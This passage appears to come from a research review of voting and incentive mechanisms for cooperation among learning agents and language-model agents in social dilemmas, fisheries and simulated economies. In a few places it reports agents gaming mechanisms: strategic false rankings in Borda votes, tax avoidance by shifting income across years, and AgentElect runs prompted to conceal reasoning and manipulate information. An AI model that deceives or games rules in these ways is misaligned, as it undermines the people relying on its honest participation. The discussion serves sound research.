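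In pairwise voting, an agent decides separately how to treat each of the others. In neighbourhood voting, it makes one decision that affects the whole group. In both versions, mutual cooperation earns a reward of 3 and mutual defection earns 1, while a defector facing cooperators gets 5 and a cooperator facing defectors gets 0. One Q-learner played 5,000 rounds with agents that follow tit-for-tat. With a single partner, a tit-for-tat agent repeats the partner's last move. In a group, it cooperates with probability equal to the share of other agents that cooperated in the last round. The Q-learner's rate of cooperation over the final 50 rounds was as follows:

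| Tit-for-tat agents | Pairwise | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 24 | 92% | 12% |

The payoffs explain the gap. Suppose everyone has been cooperating and the Q-learner defects once. In the pairwise version, it gains 2 from its partner in that round. In the very next round, the Q-learner cooperates again but its partner retaliates, so the Q-learner gets 0 instead of 3 and loses more than it gained.

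In a group of 25, a single defection again gains 2 at once. But each other agent then becomes only 1/24 less likely to cooperate, so the Q-learner loses 0.125 in the next round. The effect fades slowly because the tit-for-tat agents also react to each other's defections. The total expected loss is again 3, but half of it arrives more than 16 rounds later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-learner would value this loss at 2.4, more than the gain of 2, but with a factor of 0.9 it would value the loss at only 0.8, and defecting would look better.

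Even a patient learner has to detect that its defection reduces later cooperation. When about half of the 24 tit-for-tat agents cooperate, the share cooperating typically changes by 10 percentage points between rounds by chance, over twice the effect of the Q-learner's own defection. Tcaci and Huyck found that a high discount factor and a longer memory help agents cooperate. In groups of two Q-learners and one tit-for-tat agent, cooperation in the neighbourhood version fell towards 20% when the learners remembered two rounds, but reached about 72% when they remembered three and had a high discount factor.

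The result therefore concerns targeted reciprocity, in which agents cooperate when others can respond to them individually. Cooperation is harder when every response affects the whole group. A binding vote does not depend on retaliation, so it could be most useful in the large groups where tit-for-tat fails.

### Votes on competing claims to a resource

Jeremy Pitt and colleagues at Imperial College London have worked on agents that vote on the rules for sharing a common-pool resource. *Distributive Justice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a lecture based on papers from 2011 and 2012, describes the method. Each agent contributes to a common pool and requests a share. A set of agreed rules, called an institution, determines how much each agent may take, but an agent can break them by taking more. The pool can sustain the group over time but cannot meet every request in a single round.

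To decide who comes first, the institution uses several claims that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher identified as principles of fair distribution. Each claim ranks the agents by something the institution can observe:

- Equality favours agents that have received little so far.
- Need favours agents whose average requests have been low, which discourages exaggeration.
- Contribution favours agents that have paid in the most.
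- Effort favours agents that have been members for the longest time.
- Social utility favours agents that have spent time as head of the group.
- Supply and demand favours agents that have often taken exactly what the institution allocated to them.

The claims act as voters in a weighted Borda count. Each claim has a weight, and an agent's score is the weighted sum of the points it gets from the claims. The institution grants requests in full, from the highest-scoring agent down, until the pool is empty.

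The agents vote on the claims' weights after every round. Each agent votes selfishly, ranking the claims by how highly each one places that agent. The votes are counted with a modified Borda count in which tied claims share their points. A claim gains weight if it scores above the average and loses weight if it scores below. In an example by Pitt and Mertzani, three agents give three claims the following points.

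| Voter | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The average is 6, so claim 1 loses weight, claim 3 gains weight, and the weight of claim 2 stays the same.

Pitt and Mertzani compare this method with fixed weights, rationing and random allocation. Only the method with voting allowed the system to endure and benefited the agents that complied with the rules, and those agents also preferred it. It gave a more equal distribution over time than fixed weights or rationing, although single rounds were rather unequal. One would expect this from a queue in which the last agents get nothing but then move up under the equality claim.

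The agents in these simulations learn very little. The experimenters set what share of agents cheat and how often, and the agents vote by a fixed procedure. Only the weights and each agent's satisfaction with its treatment adapt. The simulations show that a group can use voting to arrive at rules that protect honest members from a given number of cheats, but they leave open whether a cheat would learn to comply. A reinforcement learner in the same institution might learn that taking too much is worth a lower place in the queue. It might also learn to submit false rankings, since even small neural networks can learn to manipulate the Borda count.

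### Votes on taxes and public spending

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-learner's table with a neural network, which can generalize to states it did not encounter in training. Some researchers use it in the AI Economist, a simulated economy whose agents gather materials, trade, build houses and pay taxes set by a planner. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, added a vote on how to invest the tax revenue. Six agents rank wood, stone and iron, and the investment makes the chosen materials more plentiful.

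Dizaji compared three systems: each agent invests its own taxes as it likes, a Borda count of the agents' rankings decides, or the planner decides without a vote. Productivity, equality and a measure based on the worst-off agent were highest when the planner decided. Under the Borda count, agents built more houses relative to how often they traded houses or building skills, but this ratio does not measure cooperation.

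In three versions of the vote, the planner counted the votes of everyone, a randomly chosen half, or only the wealthiest half. Productivity was highest when everyone's vote counted, while equality was highest with the randomly chosen half.

These rankings rest on two simulations per system, each with a different planner objective, so we can't tell how much was due to chance. They also differ from Dizaji's earlier results from a similar economy, where prosperity was highest when agents invested their own taxes, and counting everyone's vote gave the best results for both prosperity and equality. The vote does not address a social dilemma directly, because agents have to pay their taxes whatever the result, and the vote only decides which materials the money supports.

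*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) describes a related experiment with more direct cooperation, in which agents can build houses together once they call the necessary materials by the same letters. They agreed on letters fastest when the planner made the investment decisions without a vote. Dizaji speculates that voting gave the agents another way to coordinate, so they had less reason to develop a common language. But Dizaji ran each setting only once, agents in one of the experiment's two versions rarely tried to build together, and Dizaji calls the results tentative.

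*Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines a vote with a common-pool problem. Agents pick apples, which never grow back in an area the agents have picked clean. A planner taxes the harvest and redistributes the proceeds every 50 steps. The agents vote on whether the planner should maximize total welfare or equality, and the planner's reward is the change in the objective they chose.

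Both objectives suffer if the apples run out, so either winner should give the planner a reason to protect them. The taxes would then be the main check on overharvesting, and the vote would mainly affect who benefits. Each agent's reward also depends partly on the apples its visible neighbours collect, so agents are less tempted to overharvest from the start. An experiment with this game would therefore need one comparison in which the planner's objective is fixed and another in which agents are rewarded only for their own apples. Zhang and colleagues use the game to motivate a research agenda and leave open whether agents would report their preferences honestly.

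Other learning voters choose how to spend a fixed budget. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to help voters find a compromise on public projects, and *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) does so with deep reinforcement learning. Like the learners in repeated elections, these agents cannot free-ride on the outcome later. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the agents elect the tax planner, but they are prompted language models.

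### Votes to eject a player

A group can also use a vote to punish one of its members. Deep reinforcement learners do this in social deduction games, where most players belong to a crew and a hidden impostor works against them. *Hidden Agenda* (2022) trained agents to play such a game without language and found three equilibria. In one, the crew won mainly by completing its tasks, and in another, mainly by voting out the impostor. In the third, the impostor won by freezing or voting out all but one of the crew.

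The same voting rule helped the group in one equilibrium and its opponent in another. Any scheme that lets agents expel free-riders by vote could face a similar problem, because free-riders can vote too. However, these are team games, in which crew members win or lose together and have no reason to free-ride on each other. They vote to identify the impostor, so the problem resembles voting for an accurate answer, except that one voter wants the group to get it wrong.

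Researchers have also trained language models to play these games. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of Among Us in which a plurality vote ejects a player. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained one player in each game, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The other players were language models that did not learn. The trained player learned some useful ways to accuse and vote, but these did not reliably help it win. When the only reward comes at the end of a game, a voter gets little information about which of its votes helped.

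### How far a simulation can settle the question

A successful simulation can show that a mechanism works for at least one kind of learner when the designer has specified all the rewards. This is useful because theory alone cannot determine whether learners will find the good equilibrium of a vote or get stuck in the bad one. But Long's three successful runs are few even for this purpose. If the mechanism worked in only 37% of runs, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time.

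Further controls are needed to attribute the success to voting. One is to keep the enforcement but let a randomly chosen agent decide whether everyone defers. If the agents cooperate just as much, they needed the enforcement but not the vote. A second control is to remove the bonus. A third is to make the vote advisory once training has ended. If invasions then return, the agents had learned to vote for restraint without learning to practise it. These controls would be easy to try, since Long published the code.

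Even a well-controlled simulation would leave the designer's assumptions untested. In the Civilization Game, the environment detects every invasion, prevents all movement after a successful vote, and gives the bonus without taking it from anyone. The ballot contains a single proposal that treats all agents alike, so no agent can propose a rule that favours itself. According to Long, the game turns from a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma if the reward for invading is large enough relative to the penalty for being invaded. A vote that works with a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 25 might therefore fail with other values, and in a fishery or a computer network the designer is not given the true payoffs.

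## Simulations in which learners are trained or paid to raise group welfare

A designer who has already decided what a group should aim for can skip the vote and build that aim into the agents' rewards. The simplest way is to set each learner's reward equal to the group's total payoff.

### One reward for the whole group

In the five-agent public goods game, this removes the dilemma because every contribution raises the total. Some other welfare functions do not have this effect.

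| Contributors | Sum of payoffs | Lowest payoff | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.6 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 32 |

The sum and product of the payoffs rise with every contributor, but the lowest payoff first falls from 1 to 0.4 because a lone contributor becomes the worst-off agent. Learners all rewarded with the lowest payoff can therefore get stuck at zero contributions, although they would probably avoid this if they started by acting at random.

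Learners rewarded with the group's total also have trouble detecting the effect of their own choices, and more so in larger groups. In a group of five, if the other four agents act at random, their choices typically move the total by about 1 from round to round, as much as the learner's own contribution does. In a group of 25, the others' choices move it by about 2.4, so a learner needs roughly six times as many rounds to detect the effect of contributing. Selfish learners, by contrast, learn to free-ride more easily as the group grows. In the group of 25, keeping the unit earns an agent 0.92 more than contributing it, while the others' choices move its payoff by only 0.2.

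A shared reward also requires control over every agent's training. In 2025, Piche and colleagues trained language models on the sum of two players' conflicting rewards, and a selfishly trained partner could exploit these models.

A planner can avoid this requirement by paying agents from outside. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, point out that a planner with no limit on payments can always make a game fully cooperative by paying each agent the sum of the others' rewards. If all five agents contribute, the planner pays each of them 8, or 40 per round in a game that produces 10. Paying slightly more than 0.6 for each contribution would cost just over 3. The designer would have to know the right amount, whereas in adaptive mechanism design the planner learns it.

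### A planner that anticipates learning

Baumann and colleagues' main experiments have two learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Each learner cooperates with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ is its only parameter. The planner sees what both learners do and can raise or lower each learner's payoff by up to 3.

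The planner tries to raise the sum of the original payoffs, not counting its own payments. Its payments don't affect this sum in the round in which it makes them. They matter only because the learners adjust afterwards, and ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble picking up such an indirect effect. The planner therefore predicts the learners' next update:

1. Each learner will move its θ a small step in the direction that raises its payoff plus the planner's payment.
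2. The planner calculates how a change in its payments would alter that step.
3. It calculates how total welfare would change if the learner took a slightly larger step.
4. It multiplies these two effects for each learner, adds up the products, and shifts its payments in the direction that makes the result larger.

Defection earns exactly 1 more than cooperation in this game, whatever the partner does. Suppose a learner cooperates 25% of the time, its step size is 0.01, and the planner pays it x for cooperating. Its θ then changes by

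0.01 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (x − 1)

The learner drifts towards defection when x is below 1 and towards cooperation when x is above 1. Each switch from defection to cooperation adds 2 to the total, so even raising x from 0.2 to 0.3 helps by slowing the drift towards defection. The planner can therefore determine which way to move its payments long before anyone cooperates.

Baumann and colleagues also tested the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. The learners played 4,000 rounds with or without the planner, and those that had the planner then played another 4,000 without it. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged over ten training runs.

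| Game | Without planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, hunting stag gives the higher payoff if the partner does so more than half the time. The learners started out cooperating 25% of the time, so they drifted away from cooperation unless the planner raised that rate above 50%. They would not have needed the planner if they had started above 50%.

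After payments ended, total welfare fell from 5.98 to 2.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only from 6.00 to 5.73 in Chicken, where a lone defector and its partner still earn a combined 5.5.

A planner that stays active can end up paying very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded cooperation at first. Once the learners cooperated most of the time, punishing the rare defections took smaller payments than rewarding cooperation, and its payments approached zero. The prospect of a penalty then sustained cooperation, and the planner rarely had to impose one. Temporary payments might be enough for a shared fishery, since *Deep mechanism design* notes that repeated games of this kind often have both an equilibrium that preserves the resource and one that depletes it.

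### Limits of the look-ahead method

In the experiments above, the planner could create money. When Baumann and colleagues allowed it only to move payoffs from one player to the other, mutual cooperation was 98.9% in Chicken and 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but fell to 69.2% in the Stag Hunt. The large spread between runs suggests that about seven of the ten Stag Hunt runs succeeded and the rest failed. They think the Stag Hunt rate was lower because redistribution cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less attractive.

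But redistribution could solve this Stag Hunt in principle. If a lone hare hunter had to give its partner more than 1 unit of reward, hunting stag would be the better choice whatever the other player did. The planner may have failed to find this transfer because one player's switch to stag raises the total reward only if the other hunts stag too. As the learners stopped hunting stag, the planner had less and less to learn from.

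The planner's knowledge of the learners matters more. It normally had access to exact expected payoffs and the learners' internal parameters. When it had to estimate payoffs from observed rounds, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and the planner paid out over four times as much per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The method worked in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in a game with movement. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann had a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 3×3 grid. An agent gained 1 point for each coin it took, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. If both agents took coins of either colour, their rewards averaged zero. Over five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, total rewards ended somewhat above zero, though only slightly in some runs. In one run, one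 agent's reward was far below zero. Baumann calls the results mixed and the training brittle, even though the planner again had the learners' exact estimates of future reward.

### Learned taxes in the AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trains a planner by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, without look-ahead. Its main simulation is the economy to which Dizaji later added votes. The economy has 4 or 10 agents, which differ in how much they earn from building houses. Each agent's reward rises with its after-tax money and falls with its work, and an extra coin adds less reward when the agent already has many. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets the tax rates for fixed income brackets, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares.

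The planner maximises one of two welfare functions. One is an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to agents with low pre-tax incomes. The other is income equality multiplied by productivity.

The planner and the agents disrupt each other's learning, because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do. High taxes early in training can teach agents to stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents first without taxes and then with random taxes, so that they learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

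The main comparison is with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much people cut their earnings when taxes rise. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same taxes. In the full simulation, the planner did better than the formula.

| Welfare function | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 agents | Gain, 10 agents |
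|---|---|---|
| Income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% gain in the product of equality and productivity. It also reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than without taxes.

Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula an advantage by trying many values for the agents' sensitivity to taxes and using about 3, the value that produced the most welfare. A standard estimate from the simulated incomes would have been 0.87. However, a simplified version of the US federal income tax often scored higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The 8.6% may therefore overstate the gain over the best alternative.

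Some agents learned to avoid some tax by concentrating their income in certain years, so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. They could not hide income because the simulation has no action for doing so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function and on there being no responses outside the simulation. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices* explains that most tax models take people's responses from earlier research, whereas these agents learned theirs in a simplified game. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against applying the results to real economies.

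A bigger limitation for studying cooperation is that the economy contains no social dilemma of the usual kind. Productivity was always highest without taxes, so the planner traded output for equality instead of helping agents avoid an outcome that was worse for all of them.

### A later test on social dilemmas

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the AI Economist's method on three social dilemmas. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back once a patch is empty, and the planner taxes agents according to how many they have recently picked. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, and the planner can pay for cleaning. In Escape Room, two of five agents must give up points to hold a lever so that the others can collect a reward at a door.

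They compared the method with an epsilon-greedy bandit, a simple program that tries fixed settings and mostly repeats the one that has worked best. Their own method describes the game and the results so far to a language model and asks it for the next setting. The table gives the planner's final payoff and, in brackets, how many evaluation time steps each method needed.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
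|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 44.0 (587,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 24.0 (4,840) |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |

The AI Economist's method clearly beat the bandit only in Clean Up. It settled on a payment of about 2.75 for cleaning, which more than covers the cleaner's penalty of 1. The language models needed far fewer steps but often paid less than that. The step counts exclude the rounds in which the agents adapted to each new setting. As Gasztowtt and colleagues note, this puts the language models at a disadvantage, because they needed the most evaluation rounds per setting.

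Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced all of the planner's observations in the original tax simulation with constants, and the planner's performance did not change in three runs. The best taxes there apparently do not need to respond to what happens in the economy. This matters for voting because a group can vote on a fixed schedule of two or three rates much more easily than on a neural network. The median rule would not apply, though, because schedules with several rates do not lie on a single scale.

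*LLM Economist* uses language models for the workers as well as the planner. With up to 100 workers, the planner's taxes came close to those of the Saez formula. The workers have conflicting interests, but they adapt through their prompts, so the simulation does not show what happens when training continues to reward each worker for its own income.

### Cooperative agents with different ideas of fairness

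Each of these planners optimizes a single welfare function. If several companies train their agents separately, each company may choose a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that such agents can fail to cooperate even when all of them are willing to.

Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players have to choose the same concert, Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S).

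| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian function selects B because its payoffs sum to 5, compared with 4 for S. The egalitarian function selects S because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. If player 1 follows the utilitarian function and player 2 follows the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts and both get nothing, even though neither is free-riding.

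Stastny and colleagues trained agents with a version of tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function and a punishment policy that it uses when its partner appears to defect. One welfare function was the sum of rewards, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality from that sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones.

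The problem also arises when agents are not given an explicit welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also used LOLA, a method in which each learner anticipates its partner's next update for its own benefit. LOLA inspired Baumann and colleagues' planner. In the concert game, LOLA learners from different training runs had settled on different concerts and failed to coordinate when paired.

In a more complex version of the coin game, disagreement over welfare functions can lead to punishment. Some coins can be collected only if both agents step on them together, and others only by the agent of the same colour. Always taking the joint coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one agent. A welfare function that penalises inequality therefore lets the other agent sometimes take a coin of its own colour. A utilitarian partner can mistake this for defection and retaliate.

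Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, when cooperation fails completely, to 1, when the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the two functions.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 utilitarian | Agent 2 inequality-averse | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mixed pairings scored 0.12 and 0.92, so different welfare functions do not always lead to failure. The first pairing likely failed because each agent followed the function that favoured itself, whereas in the second each followed the one that favoured its partner. Companies that freely choose their agents' welfare functions would tend to produce the first pairing.

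### Flexible agents and how to exploit them

Stastny and colleagues' proposed remedy is to make agents norm-adaptive, meaning able to follow more than one welfare function. Such an agent starts with one function from a list. If its partner seems to be following another function on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function on the list. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when agent 2 accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when agent 1 did. Agents in the concert game failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

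However, a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. The concert game has the following average payoffs if two flexible players end up at each concert equally often, ignoring the rounds they need to agree.

| | Player 2 accepts both functions | Player 2 accepts only egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both functions | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

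This is a game of Chicken. Each company prefers to deploy a stubborn agent if the other deploys a flexible one, but two stubborn agents get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose player 2 insists on S and its policy forms an equilibrium with a partner that also chooses S. Player 1 then cannot earn more than 2 against that policy, because otherwise S would not be player 1's best reply. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot earn more than 1 against a player 1 that insists on B. To reach a good outcome with more kinds of partner, an agent has to give up its equilibrium policy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

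### Voting on the welfare function

A binding vote on the welfare function could prevent the mismatch. In the concert game, one player would vote for the utilitarian function and the other for the egalitarian one. If a coin toss that both can see breaks the tie, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, the same result the Nash function selects. With more than two agents, a majority can decide, and most results would be better for everyone than a failure to coordinate.

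But agents that can predict each welfare function's outcome will vote for the outcome they prefer, so they still compete for the larger share. If the utilitarian policy benefits the same three of five agents in every game, they can always outvote the other two.

The conflict could be milder if the group voted once for a long series of concert games, before the agents knew which role they would have in each. An agent that expects to be player 1 in a fraction p of the games earns 1 + 3p on average under the utilitarian function and 2 under the egalitarian one, so it prefers the utilitarian function if p is above one third. Agents that expect both roles equally often would therefore all vote for the utilitarian function, although they would disagree in any single game once they knew their roles.

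The group also needs a voting rule, and agents can disagree about that too. Stastny and colleagues make this point about "higher-order norms", the term they use for rules that settle disagreements about norms. If one operator runs the environment, it chooses the voting rule and can enforce the result, which settles the dispute. Companies that deploy their agents independently have to agree on a rule first. This may be easier than settling the original disagreement, since a company that expects many different votes cannot easily tell which rule will favour it.

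Even then, an agent can follow the result only if it has learned a policy for the winning function. In the apple-picking game by Zhang and colleagues, the agents do not need such policies because the planner pursues whichever objective wins. Without a planner, agents would have to be norm-adaptive and trained for every function on the ballot.

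## Experiments in which language-model agents elect leaders or agree on norms

A language-model agent can follow a new rule without special training because it can read the rule in its prompt. Two research groups have used simulated fisheries to test whether an advisory vote is enough to make such agents cooperate. In one study the agents elect a leader, and in the other they vote on a written norm.

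### The GovSim fishery

The election study builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A group succeeds if its stock lasts 12 months.

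A full lake supports a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Small mistakes grow quickly, because any shortfall doubles along with the fish. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on. The lake holds 98 tons at the start of the second month, 96 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 36 in the seventh, which is less than the 50 tons the agents plan to catch. To avoid this, the agents have to recalculate the safe catch as the stock changes and keep to it.

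The fishery also differs from a single round of the public goods game in that a patient agent has a selfish reason to hold back if it expects the others to do the same. An agent that took the 60 tons left by the others in the first month would earn half of what it could get from taking 10 tons a month for a year. An advisory vote could help create the expectation that the others will hold back.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but its groups succeeded in only 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 40%, while most of the other models never succeeded. Poor calculation seems to have been part of the problem, because groups lasted four months longer on average when the experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the catch above which the stock would shrink.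 The better models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery, while small ones failed without the added sentence. DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, was among the best. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

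In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. With a full-sized lake and no laws, the stock lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% it lasted and no agent starved. When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 65, the stock lasted in 20% of runs. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because that figure includes the harder pasture and river games.

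*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a shared energy reserve. Groups of four agents, all running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, could not communicate. They preserved the reserve when it could renew itself fast enough to meet their demand, and overdrew it when it could not. Later models can thus often manage an ample stock, but they could still do much better with a scarce one.

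### Electing a leader in AgentElect

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. In their framework, AgentElect, a standard group of eight agents has four candidates for leader and four voters.

Each candidate's prompt assigns it a social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much someone values their own outcome relative to other people's. Altruistic candidates put the others first, and prosocial ones want everyone to do well, including themselves. Individualistic candidates care only about their own outcome, and competitive ones also want the others to do worse. The voters have no assigned personality.

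A run lasts up to six cycles, and each cycle has five steps:

1. Every candidate writes an agenda that covers its principles for sustainable fishing, its quotas and its plan for enforcing them.
2. The voters read the agendas and choose a leader by plurality, with ties broken at random.
3. All eight agents read the winning agenda, then privately decide how much to catch.
4. The leader writes a report on the harvest and opens a discussion.
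5. The agents reflect and store what they have learned in memory.

The stock then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to 100 tons. The agendas often include fines or suspensions for overfishing, but the simulation cannot impose them. As Rehm points out, each agent still chooses its own harvest, so the vote is advisory.

Faulkner and colleagues compared eight settings: three with elected leaders, each using a different mix of candidates; four with fixed leaders, one for each personality; and one with no leader. They ran each setting ten times with a prompt that asked for honesty and ten times with one that allowed agents to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information. This gave 480 runs across three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Another 160 runs used groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, for a total of 640.

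Faulkner and colleagues report that electing leaders raised welfare, measured as the group's total catch, by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with leaderless groups. Compared with groups that had fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%, respectively.

| Model, group size and prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed leader, average of four types | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
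| GPT-4o, 8, truthful | 118.1 | 178.6 | 167.2 | 220.6 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 117.5 | 167.5 | 153.1 | 197.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, truthful | 152.8 | 178.1 | 151.2 | 173.1 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 127.0 | 133.2 | 121.9 | 165.7 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, truthful | 100.0 | 161.4 | 131.4 | 172.9 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 100.0 | 134.4 | 117.8 | 135.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, truthful | 114.2 | 213.1 | 189.8 | 224.4 |
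| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 128.9 | 205.9 | 166.1 | 211.3 |

Groups with elected leaders caught more than leaderless groups in all eight rows, but the size of the gain depends on the averaging method. The average catch across the rows is 43% higher with elected leaders, and the average survival time is 58% longer. Averaging the percentage gains from each row instead gives 45% and 122%, which are closer to the published figures. This second method gives great weight to the large groups with truthful prompting, where survival time rose from 1 cycle to 5.6.

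### Agendas, bad leaders and the effect of the vote

Besides having no election, the leaderless groups had nobody to write an agenda, propose quotas or open the discussion with a report. The prompt for writing an agenda also tells the candidates that the overall goal is to keep the community alive by fishing sustainably and sharing the catch fairly. In one sample agenda, an altruistic candidate works out that a total catch of 40 tons would allow 5 tons each. Such a plan resembles the sentence that improved results in the original GovSim, since it gives every agent a number to follow. A leaderless group with a plan like this might have done just as well.

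With Gemini 2.5 Flash and truthful prompting, the leaderless groups had no problem with overfishing. They lasted 5.9 of the six cycles, slightly longer than groups with elected leaders, but caught only about half as much. Leaders seem to have helped groups agree on a larger catch, so the gain came from better use of the stock rather than from restraint.

Survival time can mislead for the same reason. GPT-4.1 groups with a fixed altruistic leader and deceptive prompting always lasted six cycles, but caught only 102.9 tons, barely more than the 100 tons they could have caught by emptying the lake in the first cycle.

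Comparing elected groups with fixed-leader groups comes closer to testing voting, because both have a leader with an agenda. Elected groups caught 14% more than the average fixed-leader group when all rows are weighted equally. But that average includes competitive leaders, whose groups nearly always emptied the lake at once and caught about 100 tons. Without the competitive leaders, the advantage falls to 3%.

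Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elected leaders in seven of the eight rows. With GPT-4o and truthful prompting, they caught 220.6 tons, compared with 178.6 tons for groups with elected leaders. On average over the eight rows, groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught 56% more than leaderless groups, so most of the benefit of leadership did not require an election.

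An election is still useful if nobody knows in advance which candidate will lead well. Some elected groups had one candidate of each type, so choosing their leader at random would, on average, give the same mix of leaders as the four fixed-leader settings. These groups caught 17% more than the fixed-leader average. Faulkner and colleagues argue that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader. The study supports this claim better than the broader claim that voting makes agents cooperate.

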